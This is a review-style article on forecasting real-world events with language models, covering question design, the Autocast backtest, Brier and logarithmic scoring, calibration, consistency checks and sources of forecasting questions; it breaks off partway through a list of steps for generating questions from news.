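# Forecasting Real-World Events with Machine Learning: Data, Evaluation and Relevance to AI Safety

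## What it means to forecast an event, and the first attempts to automate it

Event forecasting means assigning a probability to a future event, such as an election result or a rocket launch, and later checking it against the outcome. Until recently, people made nearly all forecasts of one-off events. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to automate this work with language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots. These models are now usually given a search tool for reading the news. In 2026, the best of these systems matched top human forecasters on standard short-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

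### One question, from wording to resolution

On 17 April 2023 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question on whether Starship, the very large rocket SpaceX was about to send on its first test flight, would achieve liftoff before 1 May. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the full record, which has the same parts as almost any forecasting question. It includes a background note that SpaceX had received its launch licence on 14 April and that a frozen valve had stopped an attempt on the 17th. Under the resolution criteria, the answer would be Yes if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. The record also has three dates: the begin date (17 April), the close date after which nobody could submit a forecast (30 April), and the resolve date, when the outcome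 settled the question (20 April).

While a question is open, participants can revise their forecasts, and the site combines them into a crowd forecast. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes the Metaculus crowd forecast as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. For the Starship question, the crowd forecast was 72.5% at opening, fell to about 65% the next day, and was back up to 73.4% by 20 April. The rocket took off that day, and the question resolved Yes ten days before its close date. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline normally resolves early only if the answer is Yes, because a No has to wait for the deadline.

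Fortune (2023) reported that the booster failed to separate and that the rocket tumbled and exploded four minutes into the flight. These failures did not matter under the Metaculus rules, and that question resolved Yes. Good Judgment Open's *Will SpaceX's first Starship orbital flight test be launched successfully* (2023), a question on a rival site, closed No because it counted a launch as successful only if the first stage separated. Both answers were correct under the rules of their respective questions.

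*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test environments for forecasting models, begins its strategy instructions with the resolution criteria because a forecast of the wrong quantity earns no credit, even if the reasoning is sound. Metaculus similarly asks question writers to make the title and wording agree with the resolution conditions, though tedious detail can go into fine print.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, write the task in one line. Let *t* be the moment of the forecast, *I<sub>t</sub>* the information available before that moment, *τ* the resolution date, and *Z* a variable equal to 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. The forecaster reports an estimate of

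*P*(*Z* = 1 | *I<sub>t</sub>*), where *t* < *τ*.

For a forecast made on 18 April, *I<sub>t</sub>* includes the frozen valve but not the launch. A forecast is legitimate only if it depends on nothing outside *I<sub>t</sub>*. A person forecasting in real time meets this condition automatically, but a model tested on old questions may not.

### Statistical and judgmental forecasting

Computers have long been good at statistical forecasting, in which people fit a model to past values of some quantity and don't adjust its individual outputs. Zou and colleagues note that this works when past observations are plentiful and the world has not changed much since. Exchange rates meet these conditions, but Starship had never flown, so there was no series to extend. In such cases people use judgmental forecasting. They weigh the licence, the valve, the usual delays of new rockets and the chief executive's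 promise to retry "in a few days", and settle on a number.

This second kind resisted automation for decades, even though statistical models had done well against human judgment elsewhere. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies in which people and statistical models predicted the same outcomes from the same data, and the models almost always did as well or better. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, explain why world politics is different. A model of psychiatric patients can learn from thousands of them, but an intelligence analyst forecasting how the Syrian civil war will spill over has only that war and a few earlier conflicts that resemble it poorly. Precedents for estimating a base rate (how often events of a given kind happen) are scarce, and people disagree about which ones to count. In 2023 a forecaster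 asking whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine could look back to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but the circumstances were different. Even outcomes can be hard to classify. Analysts were still arguing in 2023 over whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria amounted to a cessation of hostilities.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) shows how far automation got before language models were widely used. It describes SAGE, a system built for a competition sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The project covered 398 questions over eight months. For some, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019, the software could read the question, find the matching data series and compute a forecast with no human help. But only about 45% of the questions had a clearly associated series,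 and participants could see data charts or machine forecasts on just 177. For the others, the team tried models tailored to elections and leaders' resignations, tools that drew on the answers to similar past questions, and a database of political events. These either covered very few questions or forecast poorly.

The machine forecasts were still useful, since the combined system of people and models was more accurate than a human-only baseline. However, people made the judgments for more than half the questions.

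### Markets, tournaments and superforecasters

By then, people were already making forecasts in prediction markets and forecasting tournaments. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract trading at $0.60 implies a 60% chance, and forecasters use "market price" to mean this implied probability. In a forecasting tournament, participants state probabilities directly and can update them. Organizers rank people or teams by accuracy, often using the Brier score (the squared difference between the probability and the outcome).

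The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 under IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme. Five university-based teams competed on hundreds of questions, most of which resolved within a year. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* reports more than a million forecasts in total, on questions such as whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. A US government account, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, credits human judgment with making the system flexible enough for almost any type of intelligence question, a flexibility that statistical models lacked.

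The Good Judgment Project, a team that included some of Mellers and colleagues, won in all four years. It trained its volunteers in probabilistic reasoning, which improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, and had many of them work in groups. Each year it also moved the most accurate 2%, called superforecasters, into elite teams.

Algorithms mattered here for combining people's forecasts. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50%, so that 70% might become 90%. The reasoning is that when many people have different evidence and all lean the same way, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than their average forecast shows. This adjustment was unnecessary for the superforecasters, who shared what they knew in discussion.

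Crowds of this sort are hard for a machine to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all participants was consistently better than the combined forecasts of only the best 5, 10 or 30. A program can therefore beat most individual forecasters and still be less accurate than the crowd.

### Testing on the future and on the past

The cleanest way to find out whether a program can forecast is a live evaluation, in which researchers record its probabilities before the outcomes exist and then wait. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that a model cannot have learned the answers in training if nobody knows them yet. But testing a model on questions that run several years takes several years, and the model may be obsolete by the end.

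A backtest avoids the wait by using events that have already happened. It relies on the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data is supposed to contain nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) describes taking a model trained on text up to 2020, asking it about 2020 to 2023, and checking the results at once. The tester can also supply news up to a chosen day, so that the model has roughly the information a human forecaster had on that day. People cannot practise this way because, as Zou and colleagues observe, someone who knows that the Soviet Union collapsed cannot train on how likely its collapse looked in 1980.

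The model is then forecasting only if later information is kept out. If an article is misdated, or a cutoff is less strict than the developer believes, the model can report a known outcome instead of predicting it. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* instructs the model to treat the forecast date as today and never to use any memory of how the event turned out. This instruction may help, but it does not remove the memory.

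### Autocast

Autocast, a backtest that Zou and colleagues released in 2022, set the pattern for later work. They intended it partly as a contribution to AI safety through better institutional decisions. An earlier dataset, ForecastQA, had used questions written by crowdworkers with no forecasting experience, and many were ambiguous or made no sense, such as "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" Autocast instead took every available question from the public platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, for a total of 6,707, of which 3,722 had resolved. Some were true/false, some were multiple-choice, and some required a number or a date, such as when the US–Canada border would reopen (8 November 2021). Each question came with its history of crowd forecasts.

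The team also collected more than 200GB of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date so that a model could read only what had appeared before a given day. They put questions that closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 in the training set and later ones in the test set. Machine learning researchers usually split data at random, but here that could reveal the outcomes of test questions during training. For example, a model could learn from a question about whether President Biden would pass a stimulus bill and then be tested on whether Trump would win in 2020. They also added a negated version of each true/false question, so that always answering "no" would score 50%.

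They then compared four kinds of model. UnifiedQA, a general question-answering model, had no forecasting training and no access to news. T5, another language model, was trained on the resolved questions but also had no access to news. The third, FiD Static, added retrieval. A keyword search picked candidate articles, a second step re-ranked them, and a version of T5 took the top ten as input along with the question.

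The fourth, FiD Temporal, imitated a forecaster who follows the news. It took the top article for each day the question was open and fed the sequence to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which produced a new forecast for each day. The training target for each day was the average of that day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome. If the Starship question had been in the training set, a day with the crowd at 65% would have had a target of 82.5%, halfway between 65% and the 100% of a Yes. Including the crowd forecast was meant to help the model learn how to respond to news, since the outcome alone doesn't show how the crowd's forecast changed over time.

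The results below are for the largest version of each model. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers. The third gives the average error on numerical questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | True/false | Multiple-choice | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 |
| UnifiedQA | 54.9 | 25.1 | not trained for this |
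| T5, no news | 60.0 | 26.8 | 21.9 |
| FiD Static | 65.4 | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| FiD Temporal | 62.9 | 36.9 | 19.5 |
| Human crowd | 92.4 | 81.0 | 8.5 |

On true/false questions, the best model was right 65% of the time and the crowd 92%. News clearly helped, and it helped larger models more. FiD Static's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 65.4% across three model sizes, while T5 without news did not improve. About half of the 775 true/false test questions were negations of the others, so a gap of a point or two between models could easily be due to chance.

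Training on the daily crowd forecasts made almost no difference to accuracy, but it may have improved calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. FiD Static had a calibration error of 40%, FiD Temporal 17%, and the crowd 8%. Zou and colleagues credit the crowd data for the improvement, but the two models also differ in design, so the comparison can't establish that the crowd data caused it.

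The crowd's 92% should also be read with care, because it comes from the last crowd forecast before each question closed, when the answer was often nearly clear, and because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. On a later set of questions, with forecasts sampled at several points while each question was open, Halawi and colleagues found that the crowd was on the right side of 50% only 77% of the time. The Autocast models could also read the news up to the closing date, yet they scored 27 points below the crowd's 92%. T5, at least, could not have been remembering answers, because its original training text dated from before 2020.

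Numerical questions were a separate difficulty because their answers ranged over many orders of magnitude and Autocast had fewer than 1,000 of them for training. Zou and colleagues therefore compiled IntervalQA, a set of about 30,000 questions with fixed numerical answers that required no forecasting. They used it to train models to give calibrated ranges, so that an 80% interval would contain the true value 80% of the time. Calibration error was 19.1% for the smallest model and 13.5% for the largest, but the intervals were still very wide.

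Outside reaction was cool. Astral Codex Ten judged the result "not very interesting" in substance, given how weak and dated GPT-2 already was.

Accuracy improved only slowly afterwards. In *AutoCast++*, Yan, Seraj and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate each article's relevance, favoured recent news and summarised the remaining articles. Relative to the baseline, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 48% and true/false accuracy by up to 8%. Even if the best earlier model improved by 8%, its true/false accuracy would reach only about 71%.

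A public competition on the Autocast (2022) dataset ran from September 2022 to April 2023 with a large prize pool, but Halawi and colleagues report that no entry came near the performance of human forecasters. By early 2024, when they wrote, current models had knowledge cutoffs later than 2022. The models' training data now covered the period of Autocast's test questions, so backtesting these models required newer questions.

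## How probability forecasts are scored

The accuracy figures for Autocast's true/false questions did not account for the confidence of each forecast. Most research on forecasting with language models instead uses the Brier score, the logarithmic score, or both, which depend on the stated probability.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let *p* be the stated probability of Yes, and let *y* be 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². The crowd forecast of 65% for the Starship launch scored (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 when the rocket took off, and would have scored 0.42 if it had not. Researchers average these scores over many questions. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

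The logarithmic score is −ln *p* if the answer is Yes and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is No. In other words, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, although some papers drop the minus sign, so that higher is better. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
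|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

A single infinite score makes the whole average infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a contest to predict solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the logarithmic score treats calling a very unlikely event impossible as "an unforgivable sin". Researchers often avoid infinite scores by setting a minimum probability. *Forecast-Dojo* counts any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, which caps the penalty at 6.9.

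Published Brier scores sometimes use different scales. The meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. *Forecast-Dojo* also adds the squared errors for all possible answers, so giving each of two answers a 50% chance scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

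A common score for numerical forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to the question "will the value be at most *x*?" and adds up the results over every possible *x*.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier wanted to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing something other than what they believed because it would score better. Suppose the true probability of Yes is *q* and the forecaster states *p*. The score is (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected score is

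*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero if the forecaster states *q* and positive otherwise. If *q* is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9. The expected logarithmic penalty is also lowest when the forecaster states *q*. In this example, it is 0.61 for stating 0.7 and 0.76 for stating 0.9.

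Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition. A score is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected result, and strictly proper if nothing else does equally well. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but many natural-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% and only 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

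Accuracy, the percentage of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects to be right 70% of the time whether they report 51%, 70% or 99%. They can't gain by misreporting which side is more likely, but they have no incentive to report 70% rather than any other number above 50%.

Strictly proper scores can still rank two forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that this can happen even with unlimited data if both forecasters are imperfect. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain why by looking at the decisions that forecasts inform. Suppose a missed flood would cost a town nine times as much as a needless evacuation. The town should then evacuate whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 10%, so a forecast's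 value to the town depends only on whether it is above or below 10%. Users with different relative costs have different thresholds. Accuracy measures performance only at the 50% threshold. The Brier score weights losses at all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. Choosing a score is therefore partly a choice about which decisions matter. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

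### When honesty stops paying

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but a forecaster who wants to win a contest may do better by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) illustrates this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin first decides whether all the later flips will land heads with probability two-thirds or one-third. Before any flips, the honest forecast for each is 50%, which has a logarithmic score of 0.69 (lower is better). Forecasting a two-thirds chance of heads every time scores about 0.64 on average if the hidden coin favours heads and 0.87 if it does not. This is worse overall, but in a long series a forecaster who guessed the hidden coin correctly will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

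The result of one election can affect the answers to dozens of questions about the following year. If researchers compare many models on such questions, the top-scoring model may be one that was overconfident in the direction that happened to be right. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since an overconfident model is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

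Errors in resolving questions also give forecasters a reason to hedge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues cite repeated mistaken or disputed resolutions on the prediction market Polymarket, and an error rate of 1% to 5% when a language model with search resolved questions. If the recorded answer may be wrong, a strictly proper score rewards the forecaster for stating the probability that the question will be recorded as Yes, rather than the probability that the true answer is Yes.

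Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, and random errors flip 2% of the recorded answers. The probability of a recorded Yes is about 2.1%. Under the logarithmic score, forecasting the true probability of 0.1% gives an expected loss of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for a forecast of 2.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected loss for the 0.1% forecast is only 0.0004 higher than for the 2.1% forecast, because the loss from a confident error can't exceed 1.

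The incentive to avoid extreme forecasts is much stronger when many of the questions have nearly certain answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues work out a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a fraction *η* of the answers are flipped. A forecaster who keeps every forecast between *t* and 1 − *t* then gets the best logarithmic score at *t* = 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*). With 2% of answers flipped, the best limits are 3.8% and 96.2%, but they improve the average score only from 0.5200 to 0.5192.

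### Calibration and its limits

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, researchers usually sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its questions that resolved Yes. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between these two numbers, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

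Good calibration is easy to achieve without knowing anything useful. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, with a separate question about each. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Exactly 1% of them become pope, so calibration is perfect, but the forecasts do not help anyone guess who it will be. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Calibration is now worse, because 20% of the cardinals given 10% became pope and none of those given 0.5% did. The Brier score nevertheless prefers this forecaster:

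- 1% for everyone: (0.99² + 99 × 0.01²) / 100 = 0.0099
- front-runners: (0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005²) / 100 = 0.0085

Dimitriadis and colleagues write the average Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, which explains this result. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is Yes, and here it is 0.0099 for both forecasters. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. The forecaster who gave everyone 1% has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination. For the one who picked front-runners, miscalibration adds 0.0005 to the score and discrimination subtracts 0.0019.

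The example also shows that a single event provides little evidence about calibration. Even if each of the five front-runners had a 10% chance, the share of them who won could only be 20% (if one won) or 0% (if an outsider did). If an outsider had won, the front-runner forecast would have scored 0.0104, slightly worse than giving everyone 1%.

Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecasts and how often events happen is not enough to show that the forecasts are useful, because the most useful ones are generally close to 0% or 100%. Statisticians now describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp (close to 0% or 100%) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

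Calibration and the Brier score can also rank language models differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained copies of one model with different scores as the reward and tested them on 965 questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648, with a calibration error of 5.7%. The copy trained on the logarithmic score had a lower calibration error, 4.3%, but a Brier score of 0.1653. The Brier scores are too close to show which copy is more accurate, but the results are consistent with the warning in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combining forecasts from weaker models, that a lower calibration error need not mean a lower Brier score.

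### Base rates and skill

An average Brier score depends heavily on the questions. If a type of event happens with frequency *b*, a forecaster who always states *b* gets an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time, but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A low average may therefore mean only that most questions were about unlikely events.

Mixing even-odds questions with questions about rare events distorts comparisons between forecasters. Paleka, Goel and colleagues consider a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who states the base rate on every question scores about 0.149. One who predicts every rare event perfectly, but still states the base rate on the even-odds questions, improves this to 0.125. One who states the base rate for the rare events, but lowers the score on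 the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, does much better, at about 0.099. Yet a government might find perfect predictions of rare events, such as wars or market crashes, far more useful.

The usual remedy is to compare each forecaster with a simple reference forecast on the same questions. A skill score expresses the improvement as a fraction:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score) / (reference's average score).

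A skill score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than the reference, and 1 means they were perfect. Brier's 1950 paper includes ten rain forecasts that score 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the skill score was about 0.55. Brier noted that this reference is slightly unfair to the forecaster, because nobody knew in advance that it would rain three times. If past records had suggested a 20% chance of rain, a reference forecast of 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

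Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show how much the choice of reference forecast can affect how good a result looks. They gave language models the text of resolved Polymarket questions, with no access to news or a search tool. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models from Anthropic had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, but the outcomes were not evenly split, and giving every question the overall frequency of Yes scored 0.216. Relative to this second reference, the Claude models' skill was only 11% to 15%, and a small Qwen model did worse than the reference. Because the models had to answer from memory, the results are weak evidence about complete forecasting systems.

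A market price is a much harder reference to beat because it includes what traders know. *Forecast-Dojo* takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and subtracts the logarithm of the market's probability for it. A forecaster who gives Yes a 75% chance when the market price implies 60% gains 0.22 if the answer is Yes and loses 0.47 if it is No. Copying the market scores zero. Paleka, Goel and colleagues favour measuring the edge over the crowd for this reason, since a model with a search tool might find the human forecast online and repeat it.

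Subtracting a reference score doesn't change the forecaster's incentive to be honest, because the forecaster can't influence the reference. Dividing by a score that depends on the outcomes can weaken this incentive slightly, though the effect is small with many questions. Researchers have also developed difficulty-adjusted scores for the benchmark ForecastBench and head-to-head points for tournaments between bots and people.

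### Consistency checks

All these scores can be calculated only after the outcome is known, so they can't help anyone choose between forecasters today on a question about 2040. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) proposes testing whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other. If a model gives 60% to a Democratic victory in a presidential election and 60% to a Republican victory, at least one of those numbers must be wrong whoever wins, because they add up to more than 100%.

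To measure the size of such errors, they imagine a trader betting against the model. Suppose a model gives Starship a 70% chance of lifting off before 1 May, and then, asked the same question in different words, says 40%. Treat these as the prices in two markets. Under the rules of this imaginary market, a trader who moves a price from *p* to *p*′ receives ln *p*′ − ln *p* dollars if the answer is Yes, and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) dollars if it is No. A negative amount is a loss. The trader moves both prices to 55.5%:

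- If the rocket lifts off, the trader loses $0.232 in the 70% market and gains $0.327 in the 40% market.
- If it does not, the trader gains $0.394 in the 70% market and loses $0.299 in the 40% market.

The profit is about $0.095 either way. This guaranteed profit, or arbitrage, is the model's inconsistency score for that pair of questions. The score is zero if the two answers agree. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least $0.01, roughly what a trader could make from a model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the checks of that kind.

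They tested ten rules on a range of 2024 models and compared the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions whose answers were known by then. Some questions came from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and a language model wrote others from news articles. The table gives correlations for five of the rules and for all ten combined. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

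| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P*(A) + *P*(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | same question, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, then *P*(A) ≤ *P*(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | *P*(A and B) is compatible with *P*(A) and *P*(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) = *P*(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
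| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined figures are only modestly better than those for MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, where the models' error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, which explains part of these correlations. The conditional check predicted Brier scores much better on both sets of questions, perhaps because it requires a model to work out how one event affects another. But it was the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters, so its correlation of 0.92 may partly reflect luck.

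A consistent forecaster can also be badly wrong, because many different sets of forecasts satisfy the same constraints on how they relate to each other. Answering 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. In the conclave, giving every cardinal 1% is consistent because the probabilities add up to 100%. The front-runner forecasts add up to 97.5%, which is inconsistent if one cardinal must win, but they have the better Brier score.

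For the same reason, repairing an inconsistency does not necessarily improve accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a 40% probability to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and 50% to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. Moving both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse.

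When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the trader's corrected prices, the model became more consistent on the rules used in the correction, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues found frequent contradictions in forecasts by a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a search tool, on questions from mid-2026. Moving its forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction, but made the Brier score 4% worse.

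*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports, by contrast, that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested outcomes well. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues put each question to GPT-5.1 separately, so its answers did not have to be consistent.

Yuan and colleagues did better by training a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. This removed 83% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the type, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Some of the gain probably comes from using more forecasts, because averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts for each question improved the score by 6.6%. But the reasoning contains evidence, missing from the probabilities alone, about which of two conflicting forecasts is more likely to be wrong.

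## Where forecasting questions and their answers come from

Comparing forecasters takes many resolved questions, because luck accounts for much of the score on any one of them. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. On average, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question. It takes about 340 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Training a model on outcomes can use tens of thousands of questions. Researchers get questions from human forecasting platforms, from templates filled with data series, and from language models that read the news.

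### Questions from forecasting platforms

Platform questions are realistic in that people wanted to forecast them, and they come with a crowd forecast or market price to compare a model against. There also seem to be plenty of them. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 3.29 million market records on Polymarket up to September 2026. But it lists far more markets on sports (357,359) and cryptocurrency (243,242) than on politics (46,883). The cryptocurrency markets mostly ask whether a price will pass some threshold or land in some range.

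Sports also dominates trading on the exchange Kalshi, accounting for 43.2 million trades in the data used in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). In a sample of 300 Kalshi questions, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that 28% were about sports, 18% about politics and 16% about entertainment.

Many of these questions are poor tests of judgment. Jia and colleagues adjusted Polymarket's prices for basketball games using recent price moves, trading volume and similar signals, but the adjusted probabilities were no more accurate than the prices themselves, and trading on them lost money in 2026. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) similarly object to questions about whether a share price will exceed some level, because better research should consistently lead to better forecasts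 and mostly doesn't for share prices.

The problem with Manifold, where people bet play money, is that anyone can ask anything, including "Will I lift weights today?" Between 1,000 and 6,000 questions resolved there each month in the second half of 2024, and more than half of each month's questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Researchers often drop questions with few forecasters, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that this also removes many reasonable ones, particularly those that resolve before many people have had time to forecast. Metaculus questions lean towards technology, and all these platforms have a disproportionate number of questions on US politics.

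The share of questions that resolve Yes varies as well. It was 42% in a set of 1,531 Kalshi questions and 15% in the 500 questions, mostly from Polymarket, used in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026). Forecasting the base rate for every question would give a Brier score of 0.24 on the first set and 0.13 on the second.

Writing good questions by hand is slow, and people still make mistakes. Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has annulled (cancelled without an answer) about 8% of its questions.

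### Questions from data series

Templates can produce many questions with little effort. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a live test of forecasting models, combines platform questions with ones that a program generates from public data. One template asks whether a country will have more events of some kind, such as protests, in the 30 days before a given date than its 30-day average over the past year. The program fills in the country and the type of event from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests worldwide. Other templates cover share prices, economic series, temperatures at French weather stations, and facts on Wikipedia such as chess ratings. Each template question asks for forecasts for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

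The table shows the topics of 6,402 questions in an early version of the ForecastBench question bank.

| Topic | From platforms | From data series | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and defence | 133 | 3,220 | 3,353 |
| Economics and business | 224 | 675 | 899 |
| Sports | 551 | 137 | 688 |
| Politics and governance | 335 | 0 | 335 |
| Health and biology | 82 | 215 | 297 |
| Science and technology | 258 | 1 | 259 |
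| Arts and recreation | 117 | 0 | 117 |
| Environment and energy | 46 | 52 | 98 |
| Other | 281 | 75 | 356 |

More than half of the bank's questions concern security, but all 3,220 security questions based on data series use ACLED data and follow just two templates. The 509 questions on share prices all ask whether a price will be higher on a later date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue that large parts of the bank therefore test how well forecasters predict a few specific series, which is closer to statistical than judgmental forecasting.

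The tests are less lopsided than the question bank. For each round, Karger and colleagues aim to draw equal numbers of questions from each of nine sources and spread them across topics within each source, so ACLED can't supply half of them. But five of the nine sources are data series whose questions come from templates, and sampling can't add kinds of questions that the templates don't cover, such as whether protests in Niger will bring down the government rather than just increase.

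### Questions written from news reports

A language model can read an article and write a question that the article answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) uses this method to build OpenForesight, a training set for the forecasting model OpenForecaster. The questions call for short free-form answers because a model can get half of all yes/no questions right by guessing, even if its reasoning is bad. One example, based on a Guardian live blog, asks who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

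The recipe has seven steps:

1. They collected 248,321 English-language articles, published between June 2023 and April 2025, from Common Crawl News, a free archive of news pages.
2. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese language model, wrote three candidate questions per article, or 744,963 in total. Each came with a short background, resolution criteria and an answer of one to three words taken from the article.
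3. A second model, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, rejected candidates that did not look forward in time, that had several possible answers, or that the article did not clearly settle. This last fault was the most common. 295,274 candidates passed.
4. The same model chose the best question from each article, preferring clear answers and events that matter to many people. This left 157,260.
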